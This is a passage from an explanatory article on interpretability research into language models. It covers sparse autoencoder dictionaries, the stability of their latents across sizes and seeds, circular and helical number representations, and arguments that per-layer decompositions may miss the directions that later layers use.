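Peng and colleagues tested them on Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). For each model, they trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings. They set k to 32 in the four smallest dictionaries, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one partner. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

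| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

These shares are hard to explain if a larger dictionary replaces all the broad latents of a smaller one with narrower latents. The persistent share fell between sizes 4,096 and 32,768, even though latents in the larger dictionary needed matches in fewer other dictionaries. But the number of persistent Gemini latents rose from 2,974 to 15,881, as expected if larger dictionaries recover more atoms along with more latents that are not atoms.

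Persistent latents also tended to be more common. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. Matching latents by their activity instead of their direction gave somewhat lower persistence at size 4,096, about 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. Matching by activity is arguably the better test for concepts in hierarchies, since the theory doesn't fix their directions.

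To test the second prediction, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. One pair of collections split datasets built from Wikipedia from all the others, and another pair split the same datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. For principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similar data do not automatically produce similar directions. But principal components are a weak baseline, because small changes in the data can rotate components with similar variances.

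The third test used categories with known members: the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, the team picked the latent and threshold that best identified its members in half of the data, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. So the largest dictionaries had not replaced latents for continents with latents for countries. However, the team had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no dictionary reliably detected the continent from the city's name alone.

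The team also searched the largest Gemini dictionary, without using these categories, for pairs in which one latent was usually active whenever a rarer one was. It found 114,762 of these parent-child pairs, some of which formed chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane.

### Molecules, and the letter that came back

To explain why broad latents split, Peng and colleagues propose that many latents in small dictionaries are "molecules", directions that add several atoms together. They illustrate this with three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every pet is either a cat or a dog. If a dictionary has only one latent for them, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and the latent is active on all pets. With two latents, the best directions are "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, each atom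 can have its own latent, and the general "pet" latent returns. They call this loss and return of a general latent mesoscale feature splitting, because it happens at intermediate dictionary sizes.

They observed this with words that start with "a". In each Gemini dictionary below, they took the latent that best identified all such words and measured how many words with a given two-letter beginning activated it:

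| Dictionary size | k | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

By 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". The "ab" latent's direction was close to a sum of two directions from the largest dictionary, 0.85 times "ab" plus 0.36 times "a", so it looks like a molecule of the child "ab" and its parent "a". This analysis treats the largest dictionary's latents as atoms, so it can't show that they aren't mixtures themselves.

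The score for the letter "a" falls and then rises as dictionary size increases, forming a U. But the largest dictionaries could also use four times as many latents per text (k) as the smallest. When the team trained smaller dictionaries with k = 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too low a k may be the main cause of splitting. An SAE that can use only one latent to represent a cat has to merge "pet" and "cat", however large its dictionary is. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a wrong L0 mixes features together. The U is therefore weak evidence for an effect of dictionary size, since the higher k may explain the general latent's return better than the larger dictionary does.

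If this account is right, many puzzling latents come from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. One Gemini latent at size 4,096 was active on data transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest dictionary had separate latents for these. The account could also explain clusters of similar directions. In 2024, Anthropic reported that the latents near its Golden Gate Bridge latent included ones for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that these directions share an atom for the area, and predict that the directions would be less similar if more latents could be active. In their own dictionaries, the median cosine between latents for "a" and for two-letter beginnings that start with "a" fell from 0.14 at size 32,768 to 0.01 at size 131,072. Here too, k doubled between the two sizes.

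At size 4,096, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share of latents that persisted from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. A small dictionary probably lacks many of the atoms in each text, so with a high k its remaining active latents have to represent arbitrary mixtures of the missing atoms. This would justify raising k as the dictionary grows, but the recovery principle assumes the same K at every size. The headline figure of about 70% therefore comes from a schedule that the theorem does not prescribe, though most latents at size 4,096 persisted with either value of k.

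### Different seeds, different latents

SAEs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights, can learn different latents, which challenges the idea of unique atoms more directly. Besides the Llama SAEs with 30% overlap, Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160m. Two of these SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. About 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unique no matter how many SAEs were trained. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

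When Peng and colleagues retrained three Gemini dictionaries with new seeds, the share of matching latents again fell with size, from 91.8% at size 512 to 87.0% at size 4,096 and 54.5% at size 32,768. The number of matches rose from 470 to 17,856. The recovery principle predicts this pattern, in which dictionaries agree on a growing number of common atoms and disagree about the rest. The new seeds had little effect on persistence. At size 4,096, 72.7% of the retrained dictionary's latents had matches in every larger dictionary, compared with 72.6% for the original.

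Other evidence supports the link between prevalence and stability. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistent dictionaries are achievable and should be a priority. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160m and paired the latents from different runs. The average cosine similarity between paired latents was 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. They had selected the settings that gave the most consistent results, so the 0.80 shows what is possible with well-chosen settings. It is also an average similarity, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of latents that pass a threshold of 0.7.

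How often a latent is active only partly explains whether it appears across SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine SAEs, but many unshared latents were active more often than the typical shared one. One possible reason is that a dictionary has more latents than it needs for some concepts. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. The latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but latents from different runs matched one another with a similarity of only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the right features and filled its spare latents differently. Disagreement between seeds therefore does not prove that there are no true features.

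Insufficient training can also cause disagreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) list four conditions under which SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents. The SAEs must have the same objective and enough data, training must come close to the best solution, and that solution must be unique. The atomic theory bears mainly on the last condition, but even if the solution is unique, SAEs can learn different latents when training doesn't reach it. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, they compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the fully trained SAE.

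More training may not remove all the disagreement. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They explain these latents as arbitrary axes within a shared region, which is a harder problem for the theory. To show how this could happen, they generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so one point can have several equally short descriptions. The postulate rules out such arrangements by requiring A to keep different lists apart. If a real model stores some features this way, the postulate is false for that part of the model, and there may be no unique set of latents to find. Gerasimov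 and colleagues caution that their simulation doesn't prove that all instability in real models arises this way.

The theory explains well why common latents are generally stable and rare ones vary. But it doesn't yet give us a way to tell whether a particular unstable latent is a rare atom that needs more data, a surplus latent, or an arbitrary axis in a region without atoms.

### What the atoms would be atoms of

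The tests support the postulate but don't establish it. The postulate assumes that embeddings are sums of features, and dictionaries could also agree about common patterns if this were only roughly true. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that every possible set of K concepts occurs. Texts don't contain every such set, and any hierarchy violates the assumption, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the hierarchies in the experiments. Only the theory's guarantee about activity applies to them.

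The atoms might also reflect the texts more than either model. Peng and colleagues compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by their activity on the same texts. About 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 with a correlation of at least 0.5. The looser matches include latents for trade tariffs (0.65) and trigonometric half-angle identities (0.58). The team suggests that different models may share "platonic atoms" that describe the world, or at least human writing, and that larger models learn more of them. If so, the latents would be very useful for describing what texts are about, but two models could still compute the same representation of trade tariffs by different steps.

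All the dictionaries describe the embedding at the end of the model, and Peng and colleagues name the residual streams inside language models as a natural next test. In Chughtai and Bushnaq's terms, the atoms are so far known only as features of the activations. The usual test of a computational primitive is hard to apply to them because no later layer uses the embedding. A search system typically compares two embeddings by their cosine, which depends only on the angle between them. Rotating every embedding in the same way would leave all the cosines unchanged, so the comparison can't single out the atoms' directions as its units. The model's earlier layers might still write the atoms as separate variables, but a dictionary trained only on the finished embeddings can't show whether they do. Researchers would have to examine how those layers produce the embedding.

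## Days of the week on a circle: a unit larger than one direction

Each of Peng and colleagues' atoms has a single direction, as does every SAE latent. A latent such as "blue square" may combine several variables in one direction, but a latent can also cover too little. Suppose a network stores the seven days as points on a circle, 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart. To find the day two days after Friday, it could rotate Friday's point by 2 × 360/7, or about 102.9 degrees. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at 205.7 and the result is 308.6, which is Sunday. The same rotation takes Saturday to 360 degrees, which is Monday.

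An SAE trained on these activations could learn one latent for each day, and all seven would be easy to label. But the network's rotation acts on the angle, and each latent covers only one value of that angle.

### Features that need two dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that gives each input on which it is active a point in a space of one or more dimensions. Some features with several dimensions are really simpler features side by side. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

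- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The inputs fall into two sets that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

Latitude and longitude could meet the first condition. Dog breeds could meet the second if each breed has its own direction, because only one breed is active at a time. A feature that meets neither condition under any choice of axes is irreducible. A full circle is irreducible because its coordinates always satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

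Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the team used two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation of the axes. The second is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. For weekdays in GPT-2, the scores were 0.95 bits and 47.5%. Taken strictly, the second condition would make seven exact points reducible, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the days. So it matters whether the network also uses the space between the days. In the language model Mistral 7B, "very early" on a given day lay towards the previous day on the circle, and "very late" lay towards the next.

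Engels and colleagues found the circles with ordinary SAEs. A sparsity penalty favours many latents spread around the circle over two along perpendicular axes, for the same reason that it favours a "blue square" latent. The team grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked for irreducible shapes. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. The team didn't know why it had found so few other interpretable examples.

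### Moving a day around the circle

To see whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the calculations.

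In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations on the word for the day or month. They moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Changing the position on the circle usually worked better than copying the values along the five directions of greatest variance from a prompt about the other day.

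The circle found with the SAE also worked. The team measured success by the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's circle gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When the team used the same two circles at layer 6, the SAE's circle gave −2.32 and the directly fitted circle gave 0.03.

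Engels and colleagues took these results as evidence that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The interventions show that the plane encodes the day and that later layers use it, but not that the models rotate anything. When the team also moved Mistral's activations to points all over the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. But this could happen without rotation if seven later neurons each measured how far the activation points towards a different day. Moving the activation outwards would scale up all seven measurements together, so the strongest would stay the strongest and the answer would still depend only on the angle.

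### Arithmetic by rotation

There is stronger evidence of rotation in small networks trained only on arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, where sums start again from zero at a fixed number p, like hours on a clock. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) outlines the algorithm they found:

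1. For a few frequencies ω = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, the network converts the input a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b.
2. It combines them with trigonometric identities, such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies. The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), these networks used three to eight frequencies. A single frequency would be fragile because it barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one. If p is 113, their scores are 1 and 0.998. With two frequencies, k = 1 and k = 30, the scores are 2 and about 1.90, so the gap is much easier to detect.

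Nanda and colleagues checked the account by examining the network's weights and removing individual frequencies, so these angles are unusually good candidates for computational primitives. Yet nobody would have guessed these angles from the inputs. At k = 30, the numbers 5 and 6 are almost a right angle apart, while 5 and 54 are nearly in the same place. The inputs on which cos(ωa) is high would look like an odd assortment of numbers.

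Modular multiplication is an even clearer example. Earlier researchers used the frequencies that suit addition to analyse networks trained on multiplication, and found nearly all of those frequencies present, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of a fixed base. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. When analysed using these exponents, the networks again show only a few frequencies, and their neurons fall into clear groups.

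Large language models seem to use similar variables for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a combination of a and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T, with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. The a term gives a line and each sine and cosine pair gives a circle, which together make a helix. For example, the position on the circle with T = 10 corresponds to the number's last digit.

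To test the model, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the activation for its first number with the helix's prediction for another number. This raised the score of the new answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its nine directions of greatest variance. Middle layers appeared to combine the helices for the two numbers into one for their sum, and later layers appeared to read the answer from it, but the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the helices. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably not the whole representation of a number.

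### Llama's detour through base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead of rotating the weekday circle in the same way. To answer "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses number circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat every 12.

The month circle is present on the word "August". But the model combines its two inputs at the last word of the prompt, in layer 18, and the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the layer 18 activation from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model usually output the total before conversion (14 in this example), sometimes with 100 added, and never named a month. In 63% of such interventions with questions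 like "twenty months after October", the model had computed the correct sum, such as 30, but had then failed to convert it.

The model's errors fit this account. If it rotated a circle, passing December would be no harder than passing June. Instead, accuracy dropped each time the total passed the end of another cycle:

| Task | Total within first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
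| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with different periods, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow whose angle gives the total modulo that group's period. Many of the neurons multiply a signal from one input by one from the other, which could supply the products in the trigonometric identities.

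This account fits the earlier interventions on the weekday circle, since the model could use that circle to identify the starting day and then use other circles for the arithmetic. Weekdays are the least tidy case, though, because one experiment worked best with Monday as 5 and another with Saturday as 0, and the team could not fully explain how the model numbers the days. The team also studied only one model, so Mistral might still rotate the weekday circle.

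A circle could also come from patterns in text. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Karkada and others that found similar shapes for months in word2vec, a much simpler method for representing words, and traced them to regularities in how words occur together. Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every model they examined, and also in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from the transformer and did no better than chance on the LSTM. Periodic structure is therefore weak evidence that a network can use the corresponding variable.

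### What a dictionary does to a curve

Representations can also form other curves and surfaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found them for ages, temperatures, years and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these shapes manifolds, but caution that the activations may not meet the strict mathematical definition.

An SAE could represent such a shape with a small group of latents that are all active across the whole shape and together span the space it lies in, or it could tile the shape, with different latents for different parts. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found a messy mixture of the two. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than it had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. When the shape represented calendar years, some latents were active only on years ending in a particular digit, while others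 covered a decade. Each had a sensible label, but no single latent represented a year's position along the curve.

Tiling could also explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different latents, because one curve can be divided in many equally good ways. These divisions resemble the arbitrary axes that Gerasimov and colleagues found within stable regions of GPT-2's activations. Tiling also makes the shapes hard to reassemble, because latents for distant parts of a curve need not have similar decoder directions. The grouping method of Engels and colleagues can therefore miss them. In a small test on colours, days and temperatures, grouping latents that were active together worked better.

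Bhalla and colleagues argue that these shapes are probably the units of computation. They moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's output changed smoothly. But fading out a "Wednesday" latent while fading in a "Thursday" latent would produce the same path, so this result does not favour the curve over separate latents for each day as the unit of computation.

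The way an SAE divides a shape depends on its design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each type of encoder can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry:

| Encoder | Where one latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from all others |
| TopK | Within a range of angles | Those that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |

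JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold that an activation must exceed for the latent to become active. TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, so it suits concepts of equal dimension, but a weekday may need two dimensions and the truth of a statement only one. The weekday circle is one example of a concept that may violate the assumptions behind these designs. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, TopK SAEs divided the weekday space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty used straight boundaries.

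Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, that allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. It found concepts that the other encoders missed, but its design also assumes a geometry. Choosing the right encoder requires some knowledge of how the network organises its concepts, which is what researchers hoped to learn from the SAE.

### Latents whose size carries the meaning

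Even a single direction can represent more than whether a concept is present. Wattenberg and Viégas pointed out that a plain sum of two items does not record their order. A weighted sum can record it through the items' relative sizes. For example, a network could store 0.7x + 0.3y for "x then y" and 0.3x + 0.7y for "y then x". *Order by Scale* (2025) reports that a small attention-only transformer records order this way.

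*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) examines SAEs trained on a model of this kind, whose task is to copy two items in order. In one SAE, the value of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with the model's attention to the first item minus its attention to the second. For 98% of latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling that single latent swapped the order in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where it was active. Someone who recorded only whether the latent was active would miss the information about order.

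This example is one latent in a toy model, and other networks may rely less on gradations. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model that reconstructs three-dimensional objects. Across 53,000 objects, its features behaved more like separate states than continuous quantities.

### Is a circle just two linear features?

Any point in a plane is a sum xu + yv, where u and v are two fixed directions. A circle therefore fits the formula of Elhage and colleagues if x and y count as separate features. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense and reject only the version of the strong feature hypothesis in which every feature has a single direction.

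If the network rotates the circle, though, treating x and y separately makes the computation harder to describe. Rotating a point by an angle φ gives

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ,  y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

Each new coordinate depends on both old ones, so the causal graph that Chughtai and Bushnaq propose needs four edges, all of which change with φ. If the plane is a single node, the rotation needs only one edge. The individual coordinates are also hard to name. On an axis that points at Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62.

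Two separate features would be the better description if some later steps used x and ignored y, while others did the reverse. Researchers could test this by changing one coordinate at a time and checking whether each affects a different behaviour. The same pair of axes would have to work for many later steps, because any single linear readout uses just one direction in the plane. The evidence would favour treating the plane as one unit if no pair of axes worked and rotating the activation by a fixed angle moved the answer by the same number of days from every starting day. Seven separate day latents would be a good description if later steps only looked up which day it was.

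In Llama 3.1 8B, one-dimensional and two-dimensional units appear in the same addition. For the circle with period 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, so odd and even numbers lie at opposite ends of a line. One direction is enough to represent parity, and two of the 28 neurons push the activation opposite ways along it. When Feucht and colleagues turned off those two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. With period 5, the total has to return to its starting point after five steps, and the neurons' combined output represents it as an angle in a plane. A dictionary that gives every unit a single direction can therefore match the parity unit but has to divide the period-5 unit.

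## A layer that computes a square: directions that only the next layer singles out

The parity unit in Llama 3.1 8B lies along one direction, so a dictionary could in principle contain it. But even when a network's next step uses a single direction, it may be impossible to identify that direction from the activations alone. Such a case is the main example in an argument Chughtai and Bushnaq made at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They claim that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation is likely to yield "features of the activations, not features of the model". The coloured shapes are one of their four examples, and the other three show different ways this can happen.

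### Three neurons and the direction that matters

Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of ten neurons that receives one number, x, and helps approximate x². Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, and the next step multiplies each result by an output weight and adds up the products. The activation has ten dimensions, but the sum depends only on the activation's component along one direction, which the output weights define. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect an SAE or a principal component analysis to find several directions in these activations, but probably not the one that gives x².

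A version with three neurons, for x between 0 and 3, is small enough to check by hand. Let the neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(x − 1),  h₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

and let the next step compute h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃:

| x | Activation | h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ | h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 1 |

The third column equals x² at whole numbers and is at most 0.25 too high between them. Seven more neurons of the same kind would extend the range to 10. The next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations along the direction (1, 2, 2). Moving the activation along (0, 1, −1) or (4, −1, −1) doesn't change the output, because the effects cancel in that sum.

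The last column belongs to a second network with the same three neurons but different output weights. Its output is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. The two networks have identical activations on every input, yet the directions they read are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11. It is therefore impossible to determine from the activations alone which of these directions a network uses.

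Principal component analysis gives the same result for both networks. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the first component accounts for 96% of the variance. Its cosine similarity is 0.80 with the direction for squares and 0.01 with the direction for odd and even numbers.

An SAE could reconstruct every activation exactly with three latents whose decoder directions point along (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). At x = 1.5, for example, the activation is halfway between the first two vectors. The latents are active when x is near 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so they would be very easy to label. On average, 1.67 of them are active. Leaving aside the decoder's offset, any exact dictionary of three latents that included the direction (1, 2, 2) would need at least two active on average. Sparsity therefore favours latents for ranges of x over the direction the next step reads.

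### Eighty thousand functions in one layer

Chughtai and Bushnaq themselves raise the objection that a researcher could find the useful direction in this example just by looking at the output weights. But this works because the layer computes only one function.

They therefore imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each applied to an input that is rarely present. Each function needs ten neurons, so a typical neuron takes part in 20 functions. This arrangement, known as circuits in superposition, resembles storing many features along overlapping directions, except that here the computations share neurons as well. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional part of the activation space, and perhaps only one direction in that part matters to later layers. The 80,000 parts would need 800,000 dimensions to stay separate, but the layer has only 40,000, so they overlap.

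The output weights no longer provide a list of the useful directions. In the example, the layer writes its results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. There are eight times as many functions as dimensions, so the results overlap there too, and no output dimension represents only one function.

The wrong directions could still look interpretable. Suppose one of the functions squares the side of a plot of land to estimate its area. Its ten neurons respond together to passages that mention such a plot, so a latent for any common pattern among the neurons will also be active on those passages. Researchers might find separate latents for small, medium and large plots, and give each a reasonable label. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect many such latents to "somewhat-but-not-quite make sense" when researchers look at the passages that activate them most.

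Researchers would see the problem when they traced what the latents do. In the version with three neurons, the next step receives one number, which takes one edge in a causal graph, whereas the three latents need three edges, with strengths of 1, 4 and 9. With thousands of overlapping functions, the latents would seem to interact with the next layer in a very complicated way, even if the network's computation was fairly simple. The same problem can arise for any operation that needs several neurons, such as checking whether a logical statement is true.

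### A curve the network ignores, and one it divides differently

Activations can also contain patterns that come from the data and play no part in the computation. In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, a network receives two numbers, x and y, and processes them independently, but every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will preserve some version of that curve. A researcher who found it might think it was important, although the network would work the same way without it.

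Real data contain a vast number of such relationships, too many for a network with limited capacity to use. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully understanding a network's activations could be harder than understanding the network itself.

In the remaining example, the network does use the curve, which runs through a ten-dimensional space, but divides it differently from the SAE. The SAE's 500 latents cover the curve with 500 short segments, while the network's later layers use 100 directions that divide most of the curve coarsely and the parts that matter most finely.

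Suppose the curve is 100 units long and the SAE divides it evenly, so that each latent covers 0.2 units. Suppose also that the network uses 60 of its directions for a crucial stretch 5 units long. Each of these directions covers about 0.08 units, so one latent spans more than two of them. The other 40 directions cover about 2.4 units each, so each one spans about twelve latents. The dictionary is therefore too coarse on the crucial stretch and too fine everywhere else, and changing its size can't correct both.

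Chughtai and Bushnaq report a similar set of latents for a curve in GPT-2 Small that represents a token's position in the text. Their finding shows that SAEs cut up curves, as they did with the years and weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, but not how GPT-2 itself divides the curve.

### Drawing a giraffe without a "giraffe" variable

Bushnaq gives another example, a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers interpret the request and set fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers use these variables to draw the picture. When someone asks for a giraffe, the later layers use only the fifty attributes, not a variable for "giraffe".

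Bushnaq guesses that an SAE trained on the later layers would still find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger one would find "fat giraffe". Every animal has a size and some degree of furriness, so latents for those attributes would always be active. A giraffe latent would be much sparser because it would be active on only a few requests.

The two descriptions make different predictions about new cases. If someone set the fifty variables to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. We couldn't predict this from a list of the animals in the data. Bushnaq thinks that algorithms which generalise well tend to use variables like these, which can take almost any combination of values, as temperature and volume can in physics. If Bushnaq is right, a method that looks for variables that are usually zero will tend to miss the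 ones these algorithms use.

One commenter replied that the example leaves out the main reason for using SAEs. The drawing network does the same thing on every input, while a language model can do a huge number of things and does only a few at a time. A variable for the height of an animal is irrelevant when the model is parsing Latin or writing code, so it can be sparse across all the text the model processes, even if it is active whenever the model describes an animal.

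The commenter also pointed out that an SAE has a limited number of latents, so it might learn fifty attribute latents rather than a thousand animal latents to leave room for everything else. With 1,000 tasks of this kind, attributes would take 50,000 latents and individual cases would take a million, so a dictionary of 100,000 latents would have room only for the attributes.

This is a good reason to expect SAEs to find separate attributes more often than the giraffe example suggests. But the incentive to separate them comes from the size of the dictionary and the variety of the text, not from how the network draws. A dictionary with several million latents would have room for the individual animals again, even though the network is the same.

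### Adding information from later layers

Several readers thought the examples were plausible but did not justify the word "doomed". One considered the activations of a single layer a very good place to start, because they contain everything the model needs from that layer to make its prediction. Another thought separate decompositions could be major progress even if researchers had to revise them later. The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and pointed out that they had written only "may be" doomed in the title.

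A related reply is that researchers can add the missing information. The gradient measures how much a small change in each neuron affects the output. In the three-neuron example, it is (1, 2, 2) for every x. A reader who experimented with Chughtai and Bushnaq's example used the gradient to find the useful direction.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had already tried to turn this idea into a general method. They first removed directions along which the activations barely varied. They then used gradients to remove directions that did not affect the next layer, and chose axes that should make the interactions between layers sparse. Compared with principal components, the method found more relevant features in a small network for modular addition and another for classifying images. In two language models, including GPT-2 Small, the interactions remained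 fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. The method also assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so it could not separate 80,000 functions in a layer of 40,000 neurons.

SAEs can also take later layers into account. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2 Small's final predictions instead of its activations. During training, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of GPT-2 and penalised any change in its output. A second version also penalised changes in the activations of later layers. At layer 6, they compared three SAEs that did similar damage to GPT-2's predictions:

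| What the SAE had to preserve | Latents active on average (L0) | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

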